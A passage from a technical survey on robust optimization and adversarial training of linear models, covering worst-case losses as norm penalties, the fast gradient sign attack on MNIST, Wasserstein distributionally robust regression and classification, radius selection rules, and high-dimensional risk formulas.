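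Their example doesn't establish the weaker claim about nonzero solutions either. It has one feature with values $2$, $1$ and $0$, and all three outputs are $1$. The loss is Euclidean, and the absolute changes in the predictions may add up to at most $\lambda|b|$. The robust weight is $(3-\lambda)/(5+\lambda^2)$ for $\lambda$ up to $3$ and zero beyond that. The robust and penalized weights both take every value between the least-squares weight of $0.6$ and zero, because with a single feature any continuous path between those two values must pass through everything in between.

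Two features are enough for the paths to separate, as adversarial training with squared loss showed on the small data set. Taking the Euclidean length as the loss does not change the robust weights, and the penalized solutions are again multiples of $(3,1)$. Let $t=\delta\|b\|_2$ be the amount that the attack adds to each error. Where both weights are positive and smaller than their least-squares values, setting the derivatives to zero gives

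$$\frac{b_1}{b_2}=\frac{3+t}{1+t},$$

which is less than $3$ for every positive $t$. At $\delta=0.4$, for example, the weights are about $(1.61,\,0.74)$. At smaller radii, the ratio is also below $3$ or the robust weights are exactly $(3,1)$, which no positive penalty leaves unchanged. The two methods therefore agree only when both weights are zero.

When no penalty weight yields the robust solution, tuning the weight by cross-validation cannot find it. Copenhaver (2018), in *Sparsity and robustness in modern statistical estimation*, concludes that robust optimization is more than another view of penalty methods. A modeler can choose an uncertainty set that describes the data and solve the robust problem directly. Which approach works better is then an empirical question.

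### Low-rank matrices

The theorem for induced norms extends to problems in which the unknown is a matrix. In matrix completion, the task is to fill in a table of which only some entries are known, such as users' ratings of films, under the assumption that a few hidden factors explain most of the ratings. The table then has low rank, and the standard method minimizes

$$\|Y-Z\|_{\text{known}}+\lambda\|Z\|_{\text{nuc}},$$

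where the first term is the Euclidean length of the errors on the known entries and the second is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $Z$. The first term is only a seminorm, because it ignores the unknown entries. To obtain this objective, Bertsimas and Copenhaver let the adversary add to each entry a linear combination of all the entries of $Z$, provided that for every $Z$ the total distortion of the known entries is at most $\lambda\|Z\|_{\text{nuc}}$. They also derive the same set from the rank. It contains every linear distortion that moves the known entries by at most $\lambda$ times the rank of $Z$, for all $Z$ with no singular value above $1$.

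The equivalence is exact, but it assumes that errors in one user's ratings can depend on everyone else's ratings, which is hard to justify. If the distortion of each user's ratings depends only on that user's own ratings and is limited by a Frobenius bound, the penalty for Euclidean loss is $\lambda$ times the Frobenius norm of $Z$. When every entry is known, that penalty shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so it does not lower the rank.

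## From 2014: a fixed attack on every example

In 2014, the same year Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out when a worst-case loss equals a penalty, image recognition researchers arrived at the same min-max problem from another direction. Szegedy and colleagues had found that neural networks misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice, and that different networks often fail on the same altered image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the networks fail because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are too nonlinear, as was commonly guessed. They tested the idea on a linear model.

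Someone attacking an image classifier can alter every image the classifier receives, so researchers gave each example its own attack budget. With squared loss, training against this attack is not exactly equivalent to adding a regularization penalty.

### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3 from 7 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1. Logistic regression minimizes the sum of $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, where $m_i=y_i(x_i\cdot b)$. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the digits, but 99% after they moved every pixel by $0.25$ in the direction that increased the loss. People can still read such digits, because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

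"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the loss's gradient. For a linear model, this is the worst possible perturbation of a given size in the maximum norm. Changing each pixel by 0.25 lowers the margin $m_i$ by $0.25\,\|b\|_1$, a sum of 784 small contributions, one from each pixel.

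*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisits this experiment and rejects linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples. Its attack moves the image along the gradient itself, not its sign, and causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion. Moving all 784 pixels by $0.25$ changes the image by a Euclidean distance of $7$. Moving the image along the weights lowers $m_i$ by the same amount over a distance of $0.25\,\|b\|_1/\|b\|_2$, which is shorter unless all the weights have the same magnitude. The linear classifier is therefore, if anything, more fragile than the sign attack suggests. The experiment does not show whether linearity also explains the failures of deep networks.

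### The penalty inside the loss

Training logistic regression against this attack means minimizing

$$\sum_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-m_i+\delta\|b\|_1}\big).$$

The lasso adds $\|b\|_1$ to the loss. Here the norm is inside the loss, so its effect depends on how well the model classifies each example. When $\delta\|b\|_1=1$, the attack adds $0.996$ to the loss of a badly misclassified example with $m_i=-5$, $0.620$ to that of an example on the boundary, and only $0.011$ to that of a confidently correct example with $m_i=5$.

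Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the penalty can, but need not, disappear once the model is confident enough. Doubling the weights doubles both $m_i$ and $\delta\|b\|_1$, so the attacked loss falls only on examples with $m_i>\delta\|b\|_1$, which lie farther from the boundary than the attack can reach. The loss rises on examples within reach. A model that fits poorly has many examples within reach, so adversarial training makes its underfitting worse.

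In this sense the lasso penalty is more pessimistic, because it penalizes large weights even when the attack could not cause any example to be misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference in a small neural network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at a radius of $0.25$, but a lasso penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only $0.0025$ left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

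The formula for logistic regression is a special case of the extension to convex losses by Ribeiro and colleagues. For a convex function $L$ of the prediction (under a mild continuity condition), it reads

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}L\big((x+d)\cdot b\big)=\max_{s=\pm1}L\big(x\cdot b+s\,\delta\|b\|_*\big).$$

If the loss grows with the absolute error or falls as the margin grows, it is obvious which sign of the perturbation is worse, but an asymmetric loss requires comparing the two. Suppose the loss is $3$ per unit when the prediction is too high and $1$ per unit when it is too low. If the prediction is $0.2$ too low and the adversary can move it by $1$, lowering it gives a loss of $1.2$ and raising it gives a loss of $2.4$, so the adversary raises it past the target.

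### Squared loss on the small data set

For the squared loss and a maximum-norm attack, the sum over examples is

$$\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\delta\|b\|_1\big)^2,$$

which is the square of the worst-case residual norm under noise bounded entry by entry. On the small data set, with inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and outputs $3$, $1$, $2$, minimizing it gives the following weights.

| Attack radius | Robust weights | Lasso strength $\lambda$ with the same weights |
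|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (7/3, 1/3) | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | (0.88, 0) | 4.24 |
| 0.5 and above | (0, 0) | 6 and above |

The second weight reaches zero at a radius of about $0.27$. At small radii the weights do not change, because $|r_i|$ has a kink at zero and the first two examples fit exactly. Models with more parameters than data can fit every example exactly, so the kink matters much more for them.

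The last row agrees with a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues derive. Starting from zero weights, a small weight $\varepsilon$ on feature $j$ lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon\,|\sum_i x_{ij}y_i|$ and raises the cost of the attack by $2\varepsilon\delta\sum_i|y_i|$. In general, zero weights are optimal if and only if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

where the numerator uses the norm that limits the attack. Here $X^\top y=(3,1)$ and $\|y\|_1=6$, so the threshold is $3/6=0.5$. For Euclidean attacks it is $\sqrt{10}/6$, which explains the radius of about $0.53$ found earlier.

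### Why the paths resemble the lasso and ridge

Every row of the table is a lasso solution, although Euclidean attacks on the same data gave weights that ridge regression never produces. The difference comes from the cross term $2\delta\|b\|_*\sum_i|r_i|$. When no residual is zero, it adds a pull on the weights in the direction

$$v=\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\,x_i .$$

If $v=0$, the remaining terms penalize only the norm, and the solution lies on the lasso or ridge path. On the small data set, $v=(1,1)$. While both weights are positive, the lasso penalty pulls in the same direction as the $v$ term, so that term changes only how fast the weights shrink. With the ridge penalty, which pulls in the direction of $b$, the $v$ term bends the path.

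The agreement with the lasso is therefore a coincidence. If the first input were $(2,0)$, $v$ would be $(2,1)$. The robust weights at a radius of $0.25$ would be $(1.5,\,0.5)$, whereas the lasso solution with a second weight of $0.5$ would have a first weight of $1.375$.

The conditions under which Ribeiro and colleagues prove a match work by forcing $v$ to be zero. Their limit on the size of the weights is that $\|b\|_*$ is at most the smallest ratio $|y_i|/\|x_i\|$. With nonnegative outputs, no prediction then exceeds its output, so no residual is negative. Because the features average to zero, $v$ is zero and the absolute residuals add up to $\sum_iy_i$. The robust weights then also minimize

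$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+\big(\delta\|b\|_*+\bar y\big)^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. This is a penalty that depends on the weights only through their norm.

The resemblance extends beyond these conditions. The researchers traced the solutions on a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients, which has ten measurements and a disease progression score for each patient. The paths of the lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training are almost indistinguishable, even where the predictions exceed some of the outputs. The paths of ridge regression and Euclidean adversarial training are also similar, except that the adversarial weights reach zero at a finite radius. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) had already reported both similarities in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*.

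Their explanation is that features distributed symmetrically about zero make $v$ average out in large samples. That argument treats the sign of a residual as unrelated to the input, but a model with shrunken weights predicts too low exactly where the outputs are high. For Gaussian data this does no harm. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the expected loss under Euclidean attack in that case, which in terms of the mean squared error $R$ is

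$$R+2\delta\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\|b\|_2\sqrt R+\delta^2\|b\|_2^2 .$$

The adversarial error depends on the weights only through $R$ and the norm, and it increases in both. The weights that minimize it must therefore have the smallest $R$ among all weights with the same norm, which makes them a ridge solution for the true distribution. The same reasoning with $\|b\|_1$ leads to the lasso.

### A radius that ignores the noise level

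The zero threshold does not change when all the outputs double, since both its numerator and its denominator double. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to set the radius without knowing how noisy the outputs are, a property that maximum-norm adversarial training shares with the square-root lasso. If $y=X\beta^\ast+\varepsilon$ and $\delta>3\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty/\|\varepsilon\|_1$, the predictions on the training inputs satisfy

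$$\frac1n\|X(\hat b-\beta^\ast)\|_2^2\ \le\ 8\delta\|\beta^\ast\|_1\Big(\frac{\|\varepsilon\|_1}{n}+10\,\delta\|\beta^\ast\|_1\Big).$$

The lasso has a similar bound, but its $\lambda$ must scale with the noise. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, Xie and Huo showed in 2024 that adversarial training also matches the lasso's faster rate, which requires a sparse $\beta^\ast$ and features that are not too strongly dependent.

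In practice they drop the factor of 3, draw $\varepsilon$ at random from a Gaussian many times, and take the 95th percentile of the ratio. The input error that this radius protects against shrinks as the sample grows, as it does with the penalty that Belloni and colleagues recommend for the square-root lasso. For 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the error is about $0.16$ with 1,000 examples and $0.016$ with 100,000.

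On seven regression data sets, adversarial training with this default explained at most 5 percentage points less of the variance in the test outputs than a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the two tied on three. Under maximum-norm attacks of radius $0.2$ on the test inputs, adversarial training explained more of the variance on all seven. Its lead was smallest on diamond prices, where it explained a fraction $0.64$ of the variance and the lasso $0.61$. Its lead was largest on the age of abalone, where it scored $0.18$ and the lasso $-0.37$. A negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

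### How much data robustness needs

By 2018, adversarially trained networks performed much better on training data than on test data. One network for small color photographs reached 96% accuracy under attack on its training images but 47% on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) studied the cause of this gap using linear classifiers. The Rademacher complexity of a set of models measures how well its best member can match random labels on the sample, and it bounds how far the training loss can be from the expected loss.

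Let the weights satisfy $\|b\|_q\le W$, and let $p$ be the number of features. A maximum-norm attack lowers every margin by $\delta\|b\|_1$. The largest value of $\|b\|_1$ under the constraint is $Wp^{1-1/q}$, and a random sum of $n$ signs has a typical size of $\sqrt n$, so the attack adds at most

$$\delta W\,\frac{p^{\,1-1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. The complexity under attack is never below the ordinary one, and never below a constant times this term. With Euclidean weights of norm at most 1, 784 features, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the term is $0.089$. If the limit is on the sum of absolute weights ($q=1$), the factor $p^{1-1/q}$ is 1 and the term falls to $0.003$.

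The size of this effect depends on the data. If every feature has a typical size of 1, the inputs have length $\sqrt p$, so the ordinary complexity under a Euclidean limit on the weights also grows like $\sqrt p$, and the attack raises it only by a fraction of about $\delta$. If the inputs have length 1 regardless of the number of features, the attack term can dominate. In experiments on MNIST with 1,000 training images, the gap widened with the number of features, and adding a lasso penalty to adversarial training narrowed it. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any norm. The same calculation shows that the dimension factor disappears when the dual norm of the attack is no larger than the norm that limits the weights, as with Euclidean attacks on Euclidean-bounded weights.

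These bounds concern the worst model in a class. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a gap in sample size that holds for every training algorithm and every type of model. In their example, the two classes are spherical Gaussian clouds. A fixed number of examples is enough to classify new points accurately, but staying accurate under a maximum-norm attack requires a number that grows roughly like $\sqrt p$.

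A simple classifier shows why robustness can require more training data. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each equal to the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, and let the weights be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training examples. With a single example, the average margin is about 10,000 and the error is well under 0.1%. But most of each weight is noise, so the absolute weights average about $4$, while the ideal weights are all $1$. An attack that changes each feature by up to $0.5$ can therefore lower the margin by about 20,000, which makes nearly every prediction wrong. With ten examples, averaging reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring the error under attack below 1%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra data altogether.

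The VC dimension is an older measure of complexity based on the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues report a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. This is compatible with the Gaussian example, because the VC dimension describes the hardest possible distribution, for which ordinary learning already needs many examples. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that additional data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models.

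### Computing the solution

The worst-case loss is convex in the weights, but alternating between attacking and training can fail to minimize it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study this procedure for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. In each round, the adversary attacks the current weights, and the learner then trains to completion on the attacked data. Suppose a feature averages $0.3$ times the label and the attack radius is $0.5$. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack shifts the average to $-0.2$ times the label, and the learner's next weight is zero or negative. If the weight is negative, the attack shifts the average to $0.8$ times the label, and the next weight is positive.

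With enough such features, the weights never settle, as in the repeated spam game. In one synthetic experiment, this procedure produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean data and zero accuracy under attack. The game still has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same weights, which are zero on all features whose average is no larger than the radius. Balcan and colleagues prove that substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimizing it also gives those features zero weight.

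Small steps also avoid the trouble. If the learner recomputes the attack after every gradient step, each step follows a subgradient (a slope at a point where the function may have a kink) of the convex worst-case loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this fact to analyze logistic regression. The method is slow, though, because the kinks in $\|b\|_1$ mean that the error after $k$ steps is only guaranteed to be of order $1/\sqrt k$.

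Ribeiro and colleagues make the objective of the classification problem smooth by adding one variable $t$. They minimize $\sum_i\log(1+e^{-m_i+t})$ subject to $t\ge\delta\|b\|_*$ (up to a scaling of $t$), projecting back onto the set that satisfies this constraint after each gradient step. For maximum-norm attacks, the projection requires little more than sorting the weights. After $k$ steps the error is of order $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with a standard acceleration technique.

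For regression they rely on an identity for nonnegative numbers $a_0,\dots,a_p$:

$$\Big(\sum_j a_j\Big)^2=\min_\eta\ \sum_j\frac{a_j^2}{\eta_j}\quad\text{over }\eta_j>0\text{ with }\sum_j\eta_j=1 .$$

The minimum is at $\eta_j=a_j/\sum_ka_k$ if no $a_j$ is zero. With $a_0=|r_i|$ and $a_j=\delta|b_j|$, the attacked loss becomes a sum of squares, so for fixed $\eta$ the problem is a ridge regression. Let $\ell_i=|r_i|+\delta\|b\|_1$ be the attacked error of example $i$. Each round solves

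$$\min_b\ \sum_i w_ir_i^2+\sum_j\gamma_jb_j^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\ell_i}{|r_i|},\quad \gamma_j=\frac{\delta\sum_i\ell_i}{|b_j|},$$

and then updates $w_i$ and $\gamma_j$ from the new weights. A feature with a small weight gets a heavy penalty in the next round, which drives some weights to zero. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. At the solution $(7/3,\,1/3)$ for the small data set, the first two examples have $w_i=2$ and the penalties are $4/7$ and $4$. Ridge regression with these values returns $6/(2+4/7)=7/3$ and $2/(2+4)=1/3$, so the iteration stays there.

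The motivating problem was to predict a trait of 504 lines of wheat from 55,067 genetic markers. The new solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex problems, did not finish in a day. The advantage is smaller on less extreme problems. With 30,000 parameters, the new solver took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default solver and 100 seconds with a commercial one. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same iteration to solve one adversarial regression for each component.

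## 2015 to 2019: uncertainty about the whole distribution

In adversarial training, the adversary changes each training example by a limited amount. But the training set is only a sample from some distribution, and new data could differ from it in ways that no small change to each example would produce. In distributionally robust optimization, the adversary therefore replaces the whole distribution with another one close to the sample. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) applied this idea to logistic regression, measuring closeness by the Wasserstein distance. Over the next few years, researchers extended it to the support vector machine and the square-root lasso. Robustness was again equivalent to a norm penalty, and for the support vector machine this equivalence no longer required non-separable data.

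### The cost of moving probability

The training set is itself a distribution $\hat P$, with probability $1/n$ on each example. To turn it into another distribution $Q$, one has to move probability from place to place, like earth from one heap to another. A transport plan lists how much probability goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$. The Wasserstein distance of order $k$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

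$$W_k(Q,\hat P)=\Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb E\,\|z-z'\|^k\Big)^{1/k}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average distance that the probability travels, order 2 gives the root mean square distance, and order infinity gives the longest distance that any of it travels. The adversary may choose any $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $\hat P$. In the three cases below, changing an output or a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can only move inputs.

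At order 1, moving one whole example a distance $D$ uses $D/n$ of the radius, so a radius of $\rho$ matches a shared budget of $n\rho$ over the sample, except that the adversary may now split an example and move only part of its probability. Some other measures of closeness, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, let the adversary change only the probabilities of the existing examples. Under these measures, a classifier with zero loss on every training example also has zero worst-case loss.

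### Order 1: the support vector machine

Write $m_i=y_i(x_i\cdot b)$ as before. For every weight vector $b$ and every data set,

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\max\big(0,\,1-y(x\cdot b)\big)=\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i)+\rho\|b\|_* .$$

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved this result for the hinge loss and the corresponding result for logistic regression. The 2015 paper had obtained the logistic result by letting the cost of changing a label go to infinity.

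The upper bound holds because moving an input by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most $\|b\|_*$, and the probability travels a distance of at most $\rho$ on average. To approach the bound, the adversary picks any example $i$ and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of its probability by a distance of $n\rho/\gamma$, in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. This uses the whole budget, and it raises the average loss by at least

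$$\rho\|b\|_*-\frac{\gamma}{n}\max(0,\,m_i-1).$$

The second term accounts for moving the probability to the margin, where the loss starts to rise. It vanishes as $\gamma$ goes to zero, however far beyond the margin the example lies. The adversary in Xu and colleagues' finite-sample theorem had to move a whole example to the margin, so the theorem required non-separable data.

Two separable points show the difference. Take a positive example at $2$, a negative example at $-2$ and a weight of $1$, so that both have $m_i=2$. The shared budget of $0.5$ that caused no loss on these data earlier corresponds to a radius of $\rho=0.25$. If the adversary splits off 1% of the positive example, which is $0.005$ of the total probability, it can move that part a distance of $50$, to $-48$. The hinge loss there is $49$, so the average loss rises from $0$ to $0.245$. If it splits off only 0.1%, the average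 loss rises to $0.2495$. The adversary can bring the average loss arbitrarily close to $0.25$ but cannot reach it. Minimizing the worst case therefore gives the penalized solution, even though the data are separable.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, extended the result to losses that need not be convex. The loss must have a largest slope $L$ and approach it far from the data, and the penalty is then $\rho L\|b\|_*$. The logistic loss meets these conditions, but its slope approaches $L$ without ever reaching it. An adversary who moves whole examples therefore always raises the average logistic loss by less than the penalty, even on non-separable data.

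The argument also shows a weakness of the order-1 model, since the worst case can depend on inputs that could never occur. Suppose the feature in the two-point example always lies between $-3$ and $3$. The adversary can then move probability at most a distance of $5$, from $2$ to $-3$, where the hinge loss is $4$. Each unit of distance raises the loss by $0.8$ instead of $1$, so the worst-case loss is $0.2$. The penalized loss of $0.25$ is still an upper bound but no longer exact. With bounded inputs, the penalty is exact if some example at or inside the margin has room to move a distance of $n\rho$ in the worst direction.

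Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show that the problem with bounded inputs is still a convex program for the hinge loss, with extra variables that account for how close each example is to the bounds. Such bounds are common. For example, pixel values have a fixed range, so an adversary cannot darken a black pixel.

### Order 2 and order infinity: squared loss and adversarial training

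Order 1 does not work for the squared loss. Suppose the adversary spends its whole budget at order $k$ on moving a small probability a long distance $D$. The probability it can move is $\rho^k/D^k$, and the squared loss there is about $D^2\|b\|_*^2$. The average loss rises by about $\rho^kD^{2-k}\|b\|_*^2$, which grows without limit if $k<2$. At order 2 the worst case is finite, and Blanchet and colleagues give it as

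$$\sup_{W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\,(y-x\cdot b)^2=\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\rho\|b\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

The proof follows El Ghaoui and Lebret's, with root mean squares in place of vector lengths. The worst attack again moves each example a distance proportional to its residual.

Taking the square root does not change the best weights. If the maximum norm measures the moves, $\|b\|_*$ is the sum of absolute weights and the problem is the square-root lasso, with a bound of $\sqrt n\,\rho$ on the noise in each column. On the small data set, $\rho\approx0.289$ corresponds to the column bound of $0.5$ and gives the weights $(1.71,\,0)$ again. If the Euclidean norm measures the moves, the problem is El Ghaoui and Lebret's, which leads to ridge regression.

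At order infinity, no probability may travel farther than $\rho$. The adversary gains nothing by splitting an example's probability among several points, because moving all of it to the worst point within that distance does the most damage. The problem therefore becomes adversarial training with attack radius $\rho$. A higher order makes the adversary weaker at the same radius, because the longest distance traveled is never below the root mean square distance. On the small data set with weights $(3,1)$, the average squared loss is $1.33$. With $\rho=0.1$ in the maximum norm, the worst case is $2.42$ at order 2 and $2.03$ at order infinity.

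Stefansson and colleagues proved that for the squared loss, splitting examples never helps the adversary at any order from 2 to infinity. The orders therefore correspond exactly to their family of budgets on the list of per-example radii. They also extended Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold for zero weights to all these orders:

$$\rho=\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n^{1/k}\,\|y\|_q},\qquad \frac1k+\frac1q=1 .$$

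On the small data set, in the maximum norm, this is $0.46$ at order 2, compared with $0.5$ for adversarial training.

### When outputs can change

An infinite cost for changing labels amounts to assuming that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this untenable in most applications and let the adversary flip a label at a cost of $\kappa$. In logistic regression, flipping the label of a correctly classified example raises its loss by $m_i$. Moving its input at the same cost raises the loss by at most $\kappa\|b\|_*$. Flipping is therefore the better attack on examples farther than $\kappa$ from the decision boundary, and the objective gains the term

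$$\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\ m_i-\lambda\kappa),$$

where $\lambda\ge\|b\|_*$ is an extra variable that replaces $\|b\|_*$ in the penalty. The new term discourages very confident predictions.

In regression with the absolute error, the penalty can lose its effect when the adversary can also change the outputs. If a unit change to the output counts as much as a unit change to the input, Gao and colleagues obtain the penalty $\rho\max(\|b\|_*,1)$. When $\|b\|_*$ is below 1, the adversary increases the error more by changing the outputs, so the penalty is the constant $\rho$ and does not shrink the weights.

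### Choosing the radius from statistical theory

Because the radius is also the penalty coefficient, a rule for the radius can replace cross-validation. The 2015 paper set $\rho$ large enough that the true distribution lies within that distance of the sample with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. But a sample approaches its distribution slowly in the Wasserstein distance. With $p$ features, the required radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/p}$ for large sample sizes $n$, so with 10 features, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

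Blanchet and colleagues only require the radius to be large enough that the true weights are the best weights for some distribution within that distance of the sample. The simpler problem of estimating a mean shows why this helps. The mean of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1 is typically off by about $0.1$. Shifting every observation by the error gives a distribution with the correct mean, so a radius of about $0.1$ is enough, even if the sample differs from the true distribution in other ways. In general, the required radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when the number of features is fixed.

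For order 2, the squared loss and Gaussian noise in the outputs, they recommend

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}}\cdot\frac{z}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is the 95th percentile of the norm of a Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the features. For 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1 and moves in the maximum norm, this gives about $6.7/\sqrt n$, one and a half times the coefficient that Belloni and colleagues recommend for the square-root lasso. If the number of features grows with the sample, a more cautious version of the rule gives about $11.2/\sqrt n$. In tests on simulated and real data, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation and did not require training the model for many candidate values.

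In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, Xie and Huo derive a radius of about $5.7\sqrt{\ln p/n}$ for maximum-norm attacks at order infinity. With this radius, the faster rate for sparse weights is of order $s\ln p/n$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero true weights. That is nearly the best any method can achieve. Stefansson and colleagues extend this to every order from 2 up, again without needing the noise level. In their simulations, orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity converged at the predicted rate.

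The theoretical results thus give the same rate for shrinking the radius, but with different constants. With 1,000 features and 10,000 examples, the three recommended radii are $0.067$, $0.112$ and $0.15$. A ball with a radius this small usually does not contain the true distribution, so the 2015 guarantee no longer applies to the worst-case loss.

### Which losses give a fixed penalty

For smooth losses and small radii, Gao and colleagues derived a general approximation. To first order, the adversary raises the average loss by $\rho$ times an average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. For a linear model, this is

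$$\rho\,\|b\|_*\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|\ell_i'|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1k+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss at example $i$. In logistic regression, the size of the slope is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At order infinity the norm is therefore multiplied by the average of these probabilities, and at order 2 by their root mean square. Both depend on how well the model fits, so the penalty is not fixed. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) uses a related theorem to treat Wasserstein problems with smooth losses as a special case of explicit regularization.

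The absolute error has a slope of $1$ or $-1$ almost everywhere, so the factor is 1, and the penalty $\rho\|b\|_*$ is exact at every order. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, found a second way for the factor to be constant. Quantile regression predicts, for instance, the level that demand will stay below 90% of the time. Its loss is $\alpha$ per unit when the prediction is too low and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it is too high, with $\alpha=0.9$ in this example. Once the constant term is chosen optimally, a share $1-\alpha$ of the outputs lies above the predictions, whatever the other weights are. The slopes then have the same average size for all weights:

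$$c=\big(\alpha^q(1-\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^q\alpha\big)^{1/q}.$$

The worst-case loss, minimized over the constant term, equals the ordinary minimized loss plus $c\rho\|(b,-1)\|_*$. The entry $-1$ appears because the adversary may also change the outputs. For the 90% quantile, $c$ is $0.9$ at order 1, $0.3$ at order 2 and $0.18$ at order infinity. Zhang and colleagues prove that for orders above 1, the only convex losses that satisfy an equality of this form are the quantile loss and its shifted and rescaled versions. The result for the squared loss is consistent with this because its penalty is added to the root mean squared error, not to the average loss.

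The robust and penalized models have the same feature weights but different constant terms. At order 2, the robust model's prediction of the 90% quantile is higher by $1.33\,\rho\,\|(b,-1)\|_*$. This can improve predictions because sample estimates of high quantiles tend to be too low. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the robust model predicted better than the penalized one at small radii.

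## From 2020: exact error formulas in high dimensions

The guarantees for the radii recommended in distributionally robust regression hold only up to a constant, as do most bounds on the amount of data needed for robustness. From 2020, several groups computed the exact error of adversarially trained linear models. They assumed Gaussian inputs and let the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow together, with the ratio $n/p$ fixed. In this limit, the error on new data converges to a number that depends on the ratio, the noise and the attack radius, but not on the particular sample.

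Least squares without an attack shows why the ratio matters. If the features are independent and both they and the output noise have variance 1, the expected squared error on new data converges to $n/(n-p)$ for $n>p$. With ten examples per feature the error stays near $1.11$, and with two it stays near $2$, however large the data set is. If $p$ stayed fixed while $n$ grew, the error would fall to $1$, and the part due to estimating the weights would disappear from the analysis.

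### The robust risk of a fixed model

Let $y=x\cdot\beta^\ast+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For fixed weights $b$, the residual on a new example is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$R=\sigma^2+\|b-\beta^\ast\|_2^2,$$

which is the standard risk. The average absolute value of a Gaussian residual is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt R\approx0.80\sqrt R$, so averaging the worst-case squared loss $(|r|+\delta\|b\|_2)^2$ for a Euclidean attack of radius $\delta$ gives the robust risk, the same formula as earlier for Gaussian data:

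$$R+2\delta\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\|b\|_2\sqrt R+\delta^2\|b\|_2^2 .$$

With noise variance $1$, a true weight vector of norm $1$ and a radius of $0.5$, multiples of the true weights have the following risks.

| Weights | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta^\ast$ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| $0.8\,\beta^\ast$ | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| $0.6\,\beta^\ast$ | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| $0.515\,\beta^\ast$ | 1.24 | 1.76 |
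| $0$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the true model does worse than a model that always predicts zero. The attack is small by the usual standard, since an input with 1,000 such features has a length of about $32$.

By the earlier argument for Gaussian data, the best robust weights are a ridge solution for the true distribution, here $b=\beta^\ast/(1+\gamma)$. Setting the gradient of the robust risk to zero gives the ridge coefficient per example:

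$$\gamma=\frac{\delta^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\delta A}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\delta/A},\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt R}{\|b\|_2}.$$

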